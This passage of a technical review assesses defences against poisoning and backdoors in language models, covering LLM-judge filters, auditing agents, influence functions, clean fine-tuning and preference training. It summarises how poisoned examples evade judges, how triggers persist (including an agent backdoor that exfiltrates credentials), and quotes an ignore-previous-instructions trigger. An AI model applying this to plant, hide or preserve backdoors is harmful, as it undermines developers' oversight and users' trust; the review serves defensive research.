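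There are other possible explanations. The 14 remaining poisoned examples were the ones ChatGPT had rated most accurate, so they were probably the mildest. Training was also shorter if Yan and colleagues kept their usual settings of three passes over the data in batches of 128, which would give about 215 weight updates instead of 1,219. Retraining on a random sample of the same size would have shown how much of the effect came from the ratings and how much from the smaller dataset, but they report no such test. For Biden, a random sample would have contained about 92 poisoned examples, probably enough to preserve much of the negative slant.

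### The cost of discarding four-fifths of the data

This filter is practical only if discarding the data doesn't make the model much worse. Yan and colleagues cite AlpaGasus and other work from 2023 as evidence that a small amount of good data is enough for instruction tuning. But they give no quality ratings for their own filtered models, so we can't tell from their experiment how filtering affected quality.

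Alpaca's data may also be a favourable case for the filter. An older OpenAI model wrote all of it, so a developer might be glad to lose the weaker answers. Losing 82% would be much harder to accept if people had been paid to write the examples. The filter also deletes clean examples about the attacked subject, which would otherwise dilute the poisoned ones. Only seven Alpaca instructions mention Biden, and at the average rate about one would survive.

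A more lenient cut-off would keep more clean data, but Yan and colleagues do not report the distribution of ratings for clean and poisoned examples, so it's hard to say how much poison it would let through. Even a very strict cut-off can miss bad examples that nobody designed to deceive the rating model. *DKL* (2026), a study of how models learn from text, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate ordinary question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and dropped every pair rated below 10. This removed 26% of one test set and 32% of another, but only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed.

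### Instruction triggers with correct answers

Yan and colleagues did not test the filter on clean-label instruction poisoning, so what follows is inference. An accuracy rating judges the response, which the attacker left unchanged.

In the film review data that Xu and colleagues poisoned, the altered example asks for an honest opinion, shows a favourable review and gives the answer "positive". That answer is sensible under both the new instruction and the old one, so ChatGPT would probably not rate the example below a clean one. If ChatGPT marked it down for its one-word answer, it would presumably mark down the clean examples too.

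Other instruction triggers should be easier to catch. "Positive" makes no sense as a reply to a remark about applying for a PhD, and no judge can confirm that it answers an MD5 hash. If the instruction asks for the opposite sentiment, as the decoded example from Mo and colleagues does, then "positive" is the wrong answer for a favourable review. The judge would probably catch triggers that make the instruction and response incoherent together, but miss the fluent ones, which are also the ones that pass a perplexity filter.

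A language model that rates examples one at a time also cannot detect that an unusual instruction always comes with the same label.

### Judges that look at many examples

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested a judge that does compare examples. GPT-5.1-mini first reads 1,000 examples and lists suspicious themes, then removes every example that matches one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about ten of the 1,000 would be poisoned, which might be enough to reveal a repeated instruction.

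They first tried it on a known backdoor dataset in which the trigger is the word "BadMagick". The judge caught every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 6.0% of the others, far fewer than the 82% in Yan and colleagues' experiment. But this was an easy case, since a simple comparison of word frequencies also caught every poisoned example, with no false positives.

The judge failed to stop the attack that Draganov and colleagues designed themselves. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary Alpaca prompts briefly. They deleted every example that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target. GPT-5.1-mini then rated each remaining example three times for any trace of favourable sentiment, and they dropped any example with a rating above zero. In a typical surviving pair, the answer explains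 what an API is in three words. Models trained on such pairs still began to name the target as their favourite.

| Target | Poison caught by the judge | Poison caught when the judge knows the attack | GPT-4.1 names the target, 10% of data deleted at random | GPT-4.1 names the target, after the informed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 0.3% | 1.4% | 64% | 66% |
| Ronald Reagan | 0.1% | 2.3% | 80% | 64% |
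| Stalin | 1.1% | 2.8% | 33% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 5.8% | 50% | 56% |

The judge without inside knowledge flagged 7.8% of a clean control dataset, a larger share than it flagged in any poisoned dataset. It failed partly because the attack's examples had already passed a check by the same model. A real attacker who can guess which judge a developer uses could do the same by submitting only the examples that judge approves. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, also lists bias, contaminated data and deliberate manipulation among the weaknesses of such judges.

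In these tests the whole dataset was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. Yan and colleagues' counts suggest the reverse for virtual prompt injection. Someone who supplies a whole dataset could therefore carry out Draganov and colleagues' attack, but someone who contributes 1% of a collection probably could not.

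One variant of the attack is a full instruction-level backdoor that makes the model favour Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan. Half of the variant's training data was clean, and it also survived the informed judge.

Yan and colleagues mention the more drastic alternative of having a language model write new responses to all the instructions. They did not try it because it could greatly change the quality of the data. Draganov and colleagues tried something similar by having GPT-5.1-mini paraphrase every response. For Reagan, this cut the rate in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, but for the United Kingdom the rate rose from 36% to 52%. Writing new responses should work better against virtual prompt injection, where the stored instruction is harmless and only the response is slanted. It would not help against a clean-label trigger, because the new response would also be correct.

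### Auditing a dataset as a whole

A developer may only need to know whether to accept a dataset. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate whole fine-tuning jobs and give each a risk score from 0 to 10. Eight jobs used attacks from the research literature, including one with a backdoored set of insecure code, and five were harmless, including one on Alpaca. They ran 20 separate audits of each job.

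When Claude could only read training examples, it detected 23.1% of the malicious jobs at a false positive rate of 1%, and 43.1% at 5%. With more tools, including access to the finished model, it detected 56.2% at the 1% rate. Each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1% rate means one false positive, and the exact percentages are not very reliable.

In one of the eight datasets, 1% of the examples were adversarial and the rest were harmless, the same proportion as in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Egler and colleagues found this kind of attack much harder to detect from the data alone, because the few examples that the agent reads may look harmless.

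### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Influence functions avoid the question of how an example reads and estimate what it does to the model. They approximate how some measured behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more:

influence of example *i* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here *f* is the quantity the defender cares about, such as the model's error on a set of trusted answers. The gradient ∇*f* describes how *f* changes with each model weight, and ∇ℓᵢ does the same for the model's error on example *i*. The matrix *H* describes how the training error curves as the weights change. If *f* is an error, a positive result means the example makes the model worse.

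*H* has one row and one column per weight, so for a model with eight billion weights it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate *H* or leave it out and compare the two gradients directly. If training on an example moves the weights in a direction that makes a negative answer about Biden more likely, the example is suspect.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, tried this on Yan and colleagues' own poison. They added 50 slanted examples per subject, Biden and abortion, to LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 carefully chosen instructions, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. At 100 points during training, their method compares the gradient of a test question with that of a batch containing the suspect example, and with that of a batch without it. It then measures how easily the two sets of readings can be told apart:

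μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

For a given cut-off, α is the share of readings with the example that fall on the wrong side, and β is the corresponding share for readings without the example. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If the two sets overlap completely and both error rates are 50%, μ is 0. If both are 5%, μ is about 3.3. The method tries many cut-offs and keeps the μ with the largest absolute value.

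The new method ranked more than 60% of the poisoned Biden examples in its top 20%, compared with 44% for LESS, an earlier method that only averages the gradient comparisons. A random ranking would put 20% there. In one poisoned example, a short story, Biden remembers his childhood with a hint of cynicism. LESS missed it because its average was unremarkable, but the new method ranked it in the top 10% because a few of its gradient comparisons were very high.

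This is an improvement, but not yet enough to clean the data. Deleting the top fifth of the ranking would leave up to 20 of the 50 poisoned examples and remove well over a hundred clean ones. The ranking also depends on ten test questions about Biden, so the defender must already suspect that the poisoning concerns him. Influence methods are therefore better suited to explaining a slant that someone has noticed than to searching for an unknown one.

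Influence functions may also work less well when an attacker uses several triggers. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports tests with phrases such as "sudo mode" at the end of harmful instructions. Influence functions identified the poisoned examples well when there was one trigger, but their accuracy fell significantly as the number of triggers grew. RepSim, a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, performed better with several triggers. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) claims instead that influence functions outperform methods based on similar representations, but it cites earlier studies for this and is about reducing toxic output, so the direct test deserves more weight for backdoors.

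In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment on preference data, where each example records which of two responses a person preferred. They reversed 6.56% of the preferences in a set of 15,000 comparisons to favour long responses, and 4.17% in another set to favour flattering ones. They then used the comparisons to train reward models, based on Llama 3 8B, to score responses. Influence functions found the reversed preferences better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did.

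The reversals had no trigger, so the experiment did not test the method on a backdoor. The method also relied on trusted comparisons chosen to expose each bias, 2,629 for length and 171 for flattery. When Min and colleagues applied it to the original dataset with no reversals added, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged examples to be mislabelled, so about half of the flags were wrong.

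## Continuing to train on clean instructions

Filtering requires access to the training data, but a developer who downloads a finished model usually gets only its weights. Many developers then train the model further on their own examples. If those examples are clean, this training might gradually remove the backdoor without any work beyond what the developer had already planned.

### Twelve combinations of poisoned and clean data

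Xu and colleagues tested this on their four classification datasets. For each dataset, they took the poisoned model with the highest ASR, trained it further on a clean version of one of the other three datasets, and checked how often the original trigger still worked.

| Poisoned dataset | ASR before | After clean SST-2 | After clean HateSpeech | After clean Tweet Emotion | After clean TREC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
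| SST-2 | 99.31% | – | 78.90% | 97.77% | 98.46% |
| HateSpeech | 100.00% | 97.53% | – | 97.01% | 100.00% |
| Tweet Emotion | 88.49% | 73.89% | 80.34% | – | 84.70% |
| TREC | 100.00% | 100.00% | 98.44% | 99.80% | – |

Xu and colleagues report "no significant decrease" in any of these cases and conclude that further training hardly cures a poisoned model. This fairly describes the average ASR, which fell only from 96.95% to 92.24%, but two of the falls are sizeable. Training on HateSpeech cut the ASR of the SST-2 backdoor from 99.31% to 78.90%, and training on SST-2 cut that of the Tweet Emotion backdoor from 88.49% to 73.89%.

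Both figures are averages of three runs with a spread of eight or nine points either way, so the exact size of the falls is uncertain. Xu and colleagues report no significance test. They also don't give the clean model's rate, so the share of the backdoor's effect removed could be somewhat larger than the raw figures indicate. For example, if that rate were 10% on triggered SST-2 reviews, the HateSpeech training would have removed 23% of the effect.

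The amount of clean data may have mattered. Training on HateSpeech, the largest of the four datasets with 7,703 training examples, lowered the ASR by an average of 10.0 points. SST-2 has 6,920 examples and lowered it by 5.7 points. TREC and Tweet Emotion, with 4,952 and 3,257 examples, lowered it by about 1.5 points each. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, especially as they also differ in subject.

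The type of trigger may have mattered too. The starting rates for SST-2 and Tweet Emotion match the induced instruction's rates in the main experiments, so the two largest falls probably both involved rewritten instructions. The 100% rate for HateSpeech matches that of a different trigger, a phrase telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and flip its prediction.

### Why unrelated data can leave a backdoor in place

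The clean data in this experiment came from other tasks and did not contain the trigger. This matters because gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a behaviour only to the extent that the training examples are relevant to it. For each batch, it calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on that batch, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

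A classifier with just two weights shows this in its purest form. Let *x* be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one, and let *t* be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes a score and turns it into a probability *p* that the review is positive:

*s* = *a* × *x* + *b* × *t*

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Suppose poisoning has left the classifier with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5. A hostile review without the trigger scores −2, which gives a 12% probability of "positive". With the trigger, it scores 3, which gives 95%.

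The standard error measure for such a classifier changes with *b* at the following rate, where *y* is 1 if the correct label is "positive" and 0 if it is "negative":

gradient for *b* = (*p* − *y*) × *t*

In clean data *t* is always 0, so the gradient is 0 and *b* stays at 5 however long the training lasts.

Clean training can still weaken this backdoor in another way. If training on more film reviews raised *a* from 2 to 6, a hostile review with the trigger would score −1, and the probability of "positive" would drop to 27%. The trigger would be as strong as before, but the content of the review would outweigh it. Training on an unrelated task would not provide even this benefit.

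In a real language model, the weights that respond to the induced instruction also process other sentences, so training on any text changes them slightly. That could explain the small falls in most of the twelve results. But no example corrects the model's answer to the triggered prompt, so these changes have no particular tendency to remove the backdoor.

ASR can also stay at 100% even if the training weakens the backdoor, because it measures only whether the label flips. In the two-weight classifier, *b* could fall from 5 to 3 and the triggered hostile review would still come out as positive.

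Evidence from pretraining also suggests that unrelated clean data does little to weaken a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 250 poisoned documents scattered through the training text. In each of these documents, a trigger string preceded gibberish. All the models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

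Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of training text for models of the same size, and the attack worked about equally well. This suggests that larger models' ability to learn more from fewer examples does not fully explain why the attack withstood dilution.

### Clean examples on the attacked subject

A much smaller amount of clean data can have a large effect if it concerns the attacked subject. Yan and colleagues showed this for virtual prompt injection by adding correct, unslanted examples on that subject to the poisoned Alpaca data. They kept the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the data, or about 260 examples, and raised the share of clean ones from zero to 1%.

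The table compares their results with a simple prediction, calculated for this report, that the effect shrinks in proportion to the poisoned share of all examples on the subject. For example, when there are twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones, the predicted rate is two-thirds of the starting rate.

| Clean examples on the subject | Negative answers about Biden | Prediction | Marker line in Python code | Prediction |
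|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.5% | – | 29.3% | – |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 19.5% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 22.3% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 13.0% | 14.8% | 1.2% | 9.8% |

The Biden results closely match the prediction, as if the model had learned to be negative about as often as its examples were. The code attack collapsed faster once clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones. It was probably fragile to begin with, since Yan and colleagues found that it worked only from a poisoning rate of about 0.5%.

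A developer who used Alpaca unaltered would start at 17.1%, not 29.3%, because the dataset already contains 131 Python instructions, about 0.25% of the data. Going from 17.1% to 1.2% took roughly 390 additional examples. The starting figure for Biden needs no correction, because Alpaca hardly mentions him.

The clean examples seem to do little harm. When Yan and colleagues added clean pairs about Biden to unpoisoned data, the share of negative answers about him rose from 0.0% to 0.5%, and GPT-4's rating of the answers fell from 7.3 to 7.1 out of 10.

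The clean and poisoned examples were in the same dataset from the start, so this was not continued training, and the model never learned the slant without also seeing the correction. Yan and colleagues did not test training on the clean examples afterwards. That could work less well, because the backdoor would already be in place, or better, because no poisoned examples would counteract the clean ones.

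Their experiment nevertheless suggests a difference between the two kinds of backdoor stored in the weights. If the trigger is a subject, a developer can supply relevant clean examples without knowing a secret phrase, as long as the examples include the right subject. Yan and colleagues consider it realistic to cover popular programming languages but difficult to cover every controversial topic, and they note that more data also makes training more expensive.

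If the trigger is a particular wording, clean data will almost never contain it by chance. To get round this, some defences plant their own trigger before retraining.

### Clean reviews from other sources

Raghuram and colleagues tried an intermediate case in which the clean data came from the attacked task but did not contain the trigger. They took the Flan-T5-small model that they had poisoned with "Tell me seriously." at the end of positive SST-2 film reviews and trained it further on 20,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, 20,000 Amazon product reviews or, in one case, 100,000 Yelp reviews. The task was always to classify a review as positive or negative.

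They measured the ASR on SST-2 and on three other review datasets that the backdoor had spread to, and tested an unpoisoned model for comparison.

| Test reviews | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | After 20,000 Yelp | After 20,000 Amazon | After 100,000 Yelp | Share removed by 100,000 Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, short film reviews | 9.87% | 99.23% | 86.40% | 72.37% | 52.85% | 52% |
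| IMDB, long film reviews | 6.67% | 72.94% | 13.16% | 14.30% | 9.33% | 96% |
| Yelp | 2.97% | 84.97% | 11.05% | 22.47% | 4.96% | 98% |
| Amazon | 3.70% | 77.47% | 12.78% | 13.22% | 7.63% | 95% |

The extra training almost eliminated the backdoor on the datasets it had spread to, but about half of it survived on SST-2 even after 100,000 reviews. That run allowed up to 62,500 weight updates, compared with at most 8,650 in the training that planted the backdoor. Clean accuracy fell from 90.61% to 88.52% on SST-2 and rose on the other three datasets.

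The results for Flan-T5-large, which has 780 million parameters, were similar. On SST-2, its ASR fell from 99.56% to 65.13% with 20,000 Yelp reviews and to 58.55% with 20,000 Amazon reviews. On the other datasets it fell from about 35% to between 6% and 11%.

On the originally poisoned dataset, Raghuram and colleagues' results are similar to those of Xu and colleagues, although Raghuram and colleagues contrast the two. With 20,000 reviews, the ASR of Raghuram and colleagues' smaller model on SST-2 fell by 13 or 27 points. The largest fall among Xu and colleagues' twelve results, also on SST-2, was 20 points. Raghuram and colleagues' much larger falls were all on datasets to which the backdoor had spread, and Xu and colleagues do not report retesting such datasets after the clean training.

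Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the backdoor lasted longest on SST-2 because the model had learned the trigger together with other words common in SST-2 but perhaps rare in restaurant and product reviews. A simpler explanation is that SST-2 reviews are short. A long hostile review contains more evidence against the answer "positive", so it may outweigh the trigger sooner, as the stronger weight *a* did in the two-weight classifier. Testing the model on shortened IMDB reviews would help distinguish these explanations.

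Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, probably explains little of the decline. With the settings Raghuram and colleagues used, 12,500 updates would shrink an otherwise unused weight by about 1%.

### Decay over longer training

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, including one on clean examples of the attacked task.

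Souly and colleagues also saw the ASR decline slowly in a larger model during clean pretraining. They took a half-trained public version of Pythia 6.9B and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger string. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 updates.

How quickly the ASR declined depended on how Souly and colleagues had planted the backdoor. They compared three mixtures of poisoned and clean text, which differed in the number of poisoned examples per batch and in how often a poisoned batch appeared. All three gave an ASR of almost 100% at first. One then fell faster than another early on, yet had the higher ASR after 3,000 updates. The researchers draw no general rule from three cases, but their results suggest that neither the initial ASR nor a short period of clean training reliably shows how long a backdoor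 will last.

### What differs between the experiments

| | Xu and colleagues | Raghuram and colleagues | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Wording of the instruction | Phrase after the review | Fixed string in running text |
| Clean data | A different classification task | The same task with other kinds of review | General pretraining text |
| Amount | 3,257 to 7,703 examples, number of passes not stated | 20,000 or 100,000 examples, up to five passes | At least 1,700 updates on large batches |
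| Learning rate | Not stated for the clean training, 0.00005 for the poisoning | 0.0001 | Pythia's original schedule |
| Fall in ASR | 0 to 20 points | 13 to 46 points on the poisoned dataset, 23 to 80 on others | Gradual, from almost 100% |

If Xu and colleagues used the same settings for the clean training as for the poisoning, their models went through at most about 23,000 examples, counting repeats. Raghuram and colleagues' models could go through 100,000 or 500,000, at twice the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The additional training and higher learning rate alone might explain much of the difference in the results, even without the closer match between the clean data and the attacked task.

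Raghuram and colleagues' two Yelp runs are the best evidence that the amount of data matters, because they differed only in the number of reviews. Increasing it from 20,000 to 100,000 lowered the ASR on SST-2 from 86.40% to 52.85%. The source of the data matters as well, since 20,000 Amazon reviews lowered the ASR on SST-2 more than the same number of Yelp reviews. None of the three experiments compared different learning rates for the clean training.

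The effect of trigger type is harder to judge. Only Xu and colleagues put triggers in the instruction, and they tested them with the least clean data and the tasks least relevant to the attacked one. Their results show that a short round of training on another task is a poor defence, but not that an instruction trigger would survive 100,000 clean examples of the attacked task. The attackers in these three experiments also made no special effort to make their backdoors last, as a more determined attacker might.

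A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has trouble deciding when to stop training. They cannot measure the ASR without the trigger, and clean accuracy offers little guidance because it is already high in a poisoned model.

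## Preference and safety training

After instruction tuning, developers of chat models usually continue with preference training, in which the model learns from judgements about which responses are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and then scores the chat model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chat model on the recorded judgements. Developers usually want this training to make the model helpful and to stop it from assisting with harmful requests, but it might also weaken a backdoor they don't know about.

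### Poisoning a model that has already had RLHF

Xu and colleagues poisoned two versions of Llama 2 70B, the base model and the chat model, which had already gone through RLHF.

| Dataset | ASR, base model | ASR, chat model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.5% | 76.3% | 20.2 points |
| HateSpeech | 83.3% | 45.6% | 37.7 points |
| Tweet Emotion | 84.4% | 72.2% | 12.2 points |

They conclude that RLHF "can also effectively mitigate such backdoor attacks". But the RLHF came before the poisoning, so the experiment shows how well a preference-trained model resists a new backdoor, not whether RLHF would remove an existing one. The resistance was also limited, since the attack still worked more than 70% of the time on two of the three datasets.

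Even this resistance may not come from RLHF, because the two versions also differ in other ways. A chat model has usually had supervised training on instructions and may already be good at classifying reviews, which alone could slow down clean-label poisoning. In the two-weight classifier from the previous section, a poisoned positive review changes the trigger's weight in proportion to *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability the model already gives to "positive". The model therefore learns the trigger more slowly when it is already confident in the correct label. The gradient is −0.4 when *p* is 0.6, but only −0.05, an eighth as large, when *p* is 0.95.

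The difference on HateSpeech might be large because safety training probably included hateful language, which may have made the chat model's classification of such language harder to change. However, Xu and colleagues give no ASR for unpoisoned copies of either model, so part of the difference could have existed before the poisoning. They also trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) because their computing power was limited, and training all the weights might give a different result.

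### What preference training can correct

RLHF often uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write its objective in roughly this form:

maximise, on average over prompts *x*: (average reward *r*(*x*, *y*) of the model's responses *y*) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the model before this stage, which in our case is poisoned. KL measures how far the response probabilities of π have moved from those of π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

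The model generates its own responses to the developer's prompts, so the reward model can penalise a bad response only if the model produces it during training. Suppose a poisoned model gives the target output on 95% of triggered prompts and on one in 100,000 other prompts. In training on 100,000 prompts without the trigger, it would produce the target output about once. If 1% of the prompts contained the trigger, it would do so about 950 times at its initial rate, and the reward model could penalise it each time.

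The size of the resulting fall in ASR would depend on β. The optimal solution to this objective multiplies the odds of a good response over a bad one by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the difference in reward. With *d* = 1 and β = 0.1, training would cut the target output from 95% of responses to a triggered prompt to about 0.09%. With β = 0.5, the target output would still make up 72% of responses, because a larger β penalises departures from the poisoned model more heavily. As with supervised training, any change on triggered prompts outside the training set is a side effect.

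DPO does not normally sample responses during training. For each prompt it uses a recorded pair, a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, and maximises:

log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)])

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. This would directly correct a backdoor if a pair had the trigger in its prompt and the backdoor's target output as its rejected response. An ordinary preference dataset has no such pairs for a secret instruction.

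A backdoor keyed to a subject is different because ordinary prompts can trigger it. If the developer's prompts include questions about Joe Biden, a model with Yan and colleagues' backdoor will produce slanted answers during PPO. PPO can then correct the slant only if the reward model scores them lower, and GPT-4's ratings suggest that a judge may hardly penalise a subtle positive slant.

### Backdoors that survived

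The best-known test of whether a backdoor survives safety training is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* by Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reports that, in that test, backdoors that inserted vulnerabilities into code remained active after PPO with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor was planted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker may not have the access to do.

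Zhang and colleagues instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then applied clean supervised training and DPO. They gave separate models four kinds of hidden behaviour:

- Gibberish: the model responds to a trigger string with random characters. After DPO, the poisoned models did this on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The effect was still clear when the attackers had poisoned only 0.001% of the text.
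- Prompt theft: the model repeats its whole prompt after a trigger. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more text than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- False beliefs: the model prefers one product to another or gets a fact wrong, such as which of two rivers is longer. This attack has no secret string and affects anyone who asks about the comparison. The bias persisted after DPO.
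- Harmful answers: the model complies with a harmful request when a trigger follows it. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by any consistent measure.

Of these, the false beliefs most resemble an instruction-level backdoor triggered by a subject. Zhang and colleagues used new questions to test 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones. They checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, rather than counting slanted answers. The figures show that the bias survived, but not how often a user would see it.

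Their preference data could explain why only the harmful answers disappeared. It combined general assistant conversations with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset that includes many harmful requests. Training on such data teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the data probably contains little about printers or rivers. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The trigger still often made the models write nonsense. A count of unsafe answers would miss this effect, so an ASR no higher than a clean model's does not prove that a backdoor is gone.

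Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a similar attack through more stages of training. Their models were agents that type commands into a computer, and the backdoor made them download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an ordinary request. The other was a string of ten rare characters. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data using supervised training, DPO on safety preferences and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

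Zhan and colleagues took finished models that had a backdoor and trained them further as programming agents. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, which made the model send a file of credentials to the attacker. Clean supervised training had already cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 20% or less, and they asked whether reinforcement learning would remove the rest.

| Experiment | Model size | Trigger | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
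|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 4B | File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | 4B | Rare characters | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B | Code comment | 8% | – | 7% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 7B | Code comment | 20% | – | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 30B | Code comment | 7% | – | 8% |

The two sets of percentages are not comparable. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of only 7.6% per attempt would produce a rate of 92%. This measure can also hide a decline, because halving the chance per attempt from 30% to 15% would lower the rate only from almost 100% to 99.4%. However, the rare-character trigger's ASR was far below 100%, and DPO did not reduce it either.

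These results fit the argument about sampling. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models never produced the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of samples on trigger-free versions of their test prompts. Zhan and colleagues saw no malicious command in responses to 100 inputs without the trigger. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks would therefore have had almost nothing to penalise.

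The reinforcement learning in both experiments rewarded the model for completing tasks correctly, and Zhan and colleagues also gave partial credit for code that resembled the correct solution. Neither reward used human preferences, so this training was not RLHF. The DPO column is therefore the more relevant evidence on preference training, but it comes from one experiment with string triggers.

### A trigger written as an ordinary sentence

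Sanderson and colleagues got a very different result with a trigger that could pass for part of an instruction, "I need an honest answer, no games." They started with 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals and 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. They then poisoned some of the harmful examples by adding the trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) was enough for an ASR above 90%.

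They then trained the models on clean preferences from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Both DPO and PPO brought the ASR close to zero in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. In the smallest model, the ASR after clean DPO was 0% even when they had poisoned 4% of the refusals.

The clean preference data had no examples designed to correct the trigger, so the sampling argument alone would not predict such a large effect. But the data covered the same task as the backdoor, responding to harmful requests. In terms of the two-weight classifier, the training may have strengthened the tendency to refuse until it outweighed the trigger. An ordinary English sentence may also be easier to unlearn as a trigger than a rare string, because its words appear in many other prompts.

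Sanderson and colleagues argue that preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. Their evidence is that poisoning both stages works better than poisoning one. In Qwen3 1.7B, reversing only 1.5% of the DPO preferences, with no other poisoning, gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and then reversing 1% of the preferences gave 100%.

This does not quite establish their claim, because the preference training in those runs was itself poisoned, so they did not test whether the backdoor could return after clean training. Sanderson and colleagues ran a more suitable test on Llama 3 8B. They poisoned the instruction tuning, applied clean DPO and then ran PPO with a poisoned reward model, which did not bring the backdoor back. Clean DPO seems to have removed most of what the later attack needed, at least in this model.

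Their trigger only partly resembles the instruction triggers of Xu and colleagues, which replace the description of a classification task. Theirs is added after a harmful request and makes the model answer it. A brief literature search found no experiment that planted a backdoor with a rewritten task instruction and then applied clean DPO or RLHF. Training on harmlessness preferences would probably be less effective against such a backdoor, because those preferences have little to do with labelling film reviews. Preferences between correct and incorrect labels would be more relevant, but the training examples would still not contain the trigger.

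### A trigger that is a subject

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) tests a backdoor triggered by a particular subject. The attack hides promotional or false claims in the written-out reasoning of training examples on other topics. In one version, a model learns to recommend an invented textbook whenever someone asks how to study organic chemistry, although no training example asks that question. Poisoning 1% of the examples was enough to produce this behavior.

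The DPO test used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The pairs were unrelated to the attacked subject.

| | ASR | Accuracy on MATH-500, a mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 60% | 63.8% |
| After one pass of DPO | 56% | 61.8% |
| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% |

Two passes of DPO removed 15% of the backdoor's effect, assuming that a clean model never shows the hidden behaviour, as the unpoisoned 14-billion-parameter model never did in the main experiments. They also lowered accuracy in mathematics, the subject of the DPO data, by 12.6 points. The small fall in ASR may partly reflect a general decline in the model, and with 100 test questions it could also be partly due to chance.

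*Thought-Transfer*'s explanation is that the mathematical pairs conflicted with both the harmful and the useful reasoning patterns the model had learned. It recommends specialised preference data, but a developer would have to guess which subject the data should cover.

### Putting triggers into the preference data

Attacks on preference training suggest how much triggered prompts can matter. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned a reward model so that it preferred harmful answers when the trigger was present, and included triggered prompts in PPO. This had almost no effect on a model with clean instruction tuning, probably because the model kept refusing and so produced no harmful answers to reward. In the larger models, the attack worked once poisoned instruction tuning had taught the model to produce harmful answers.

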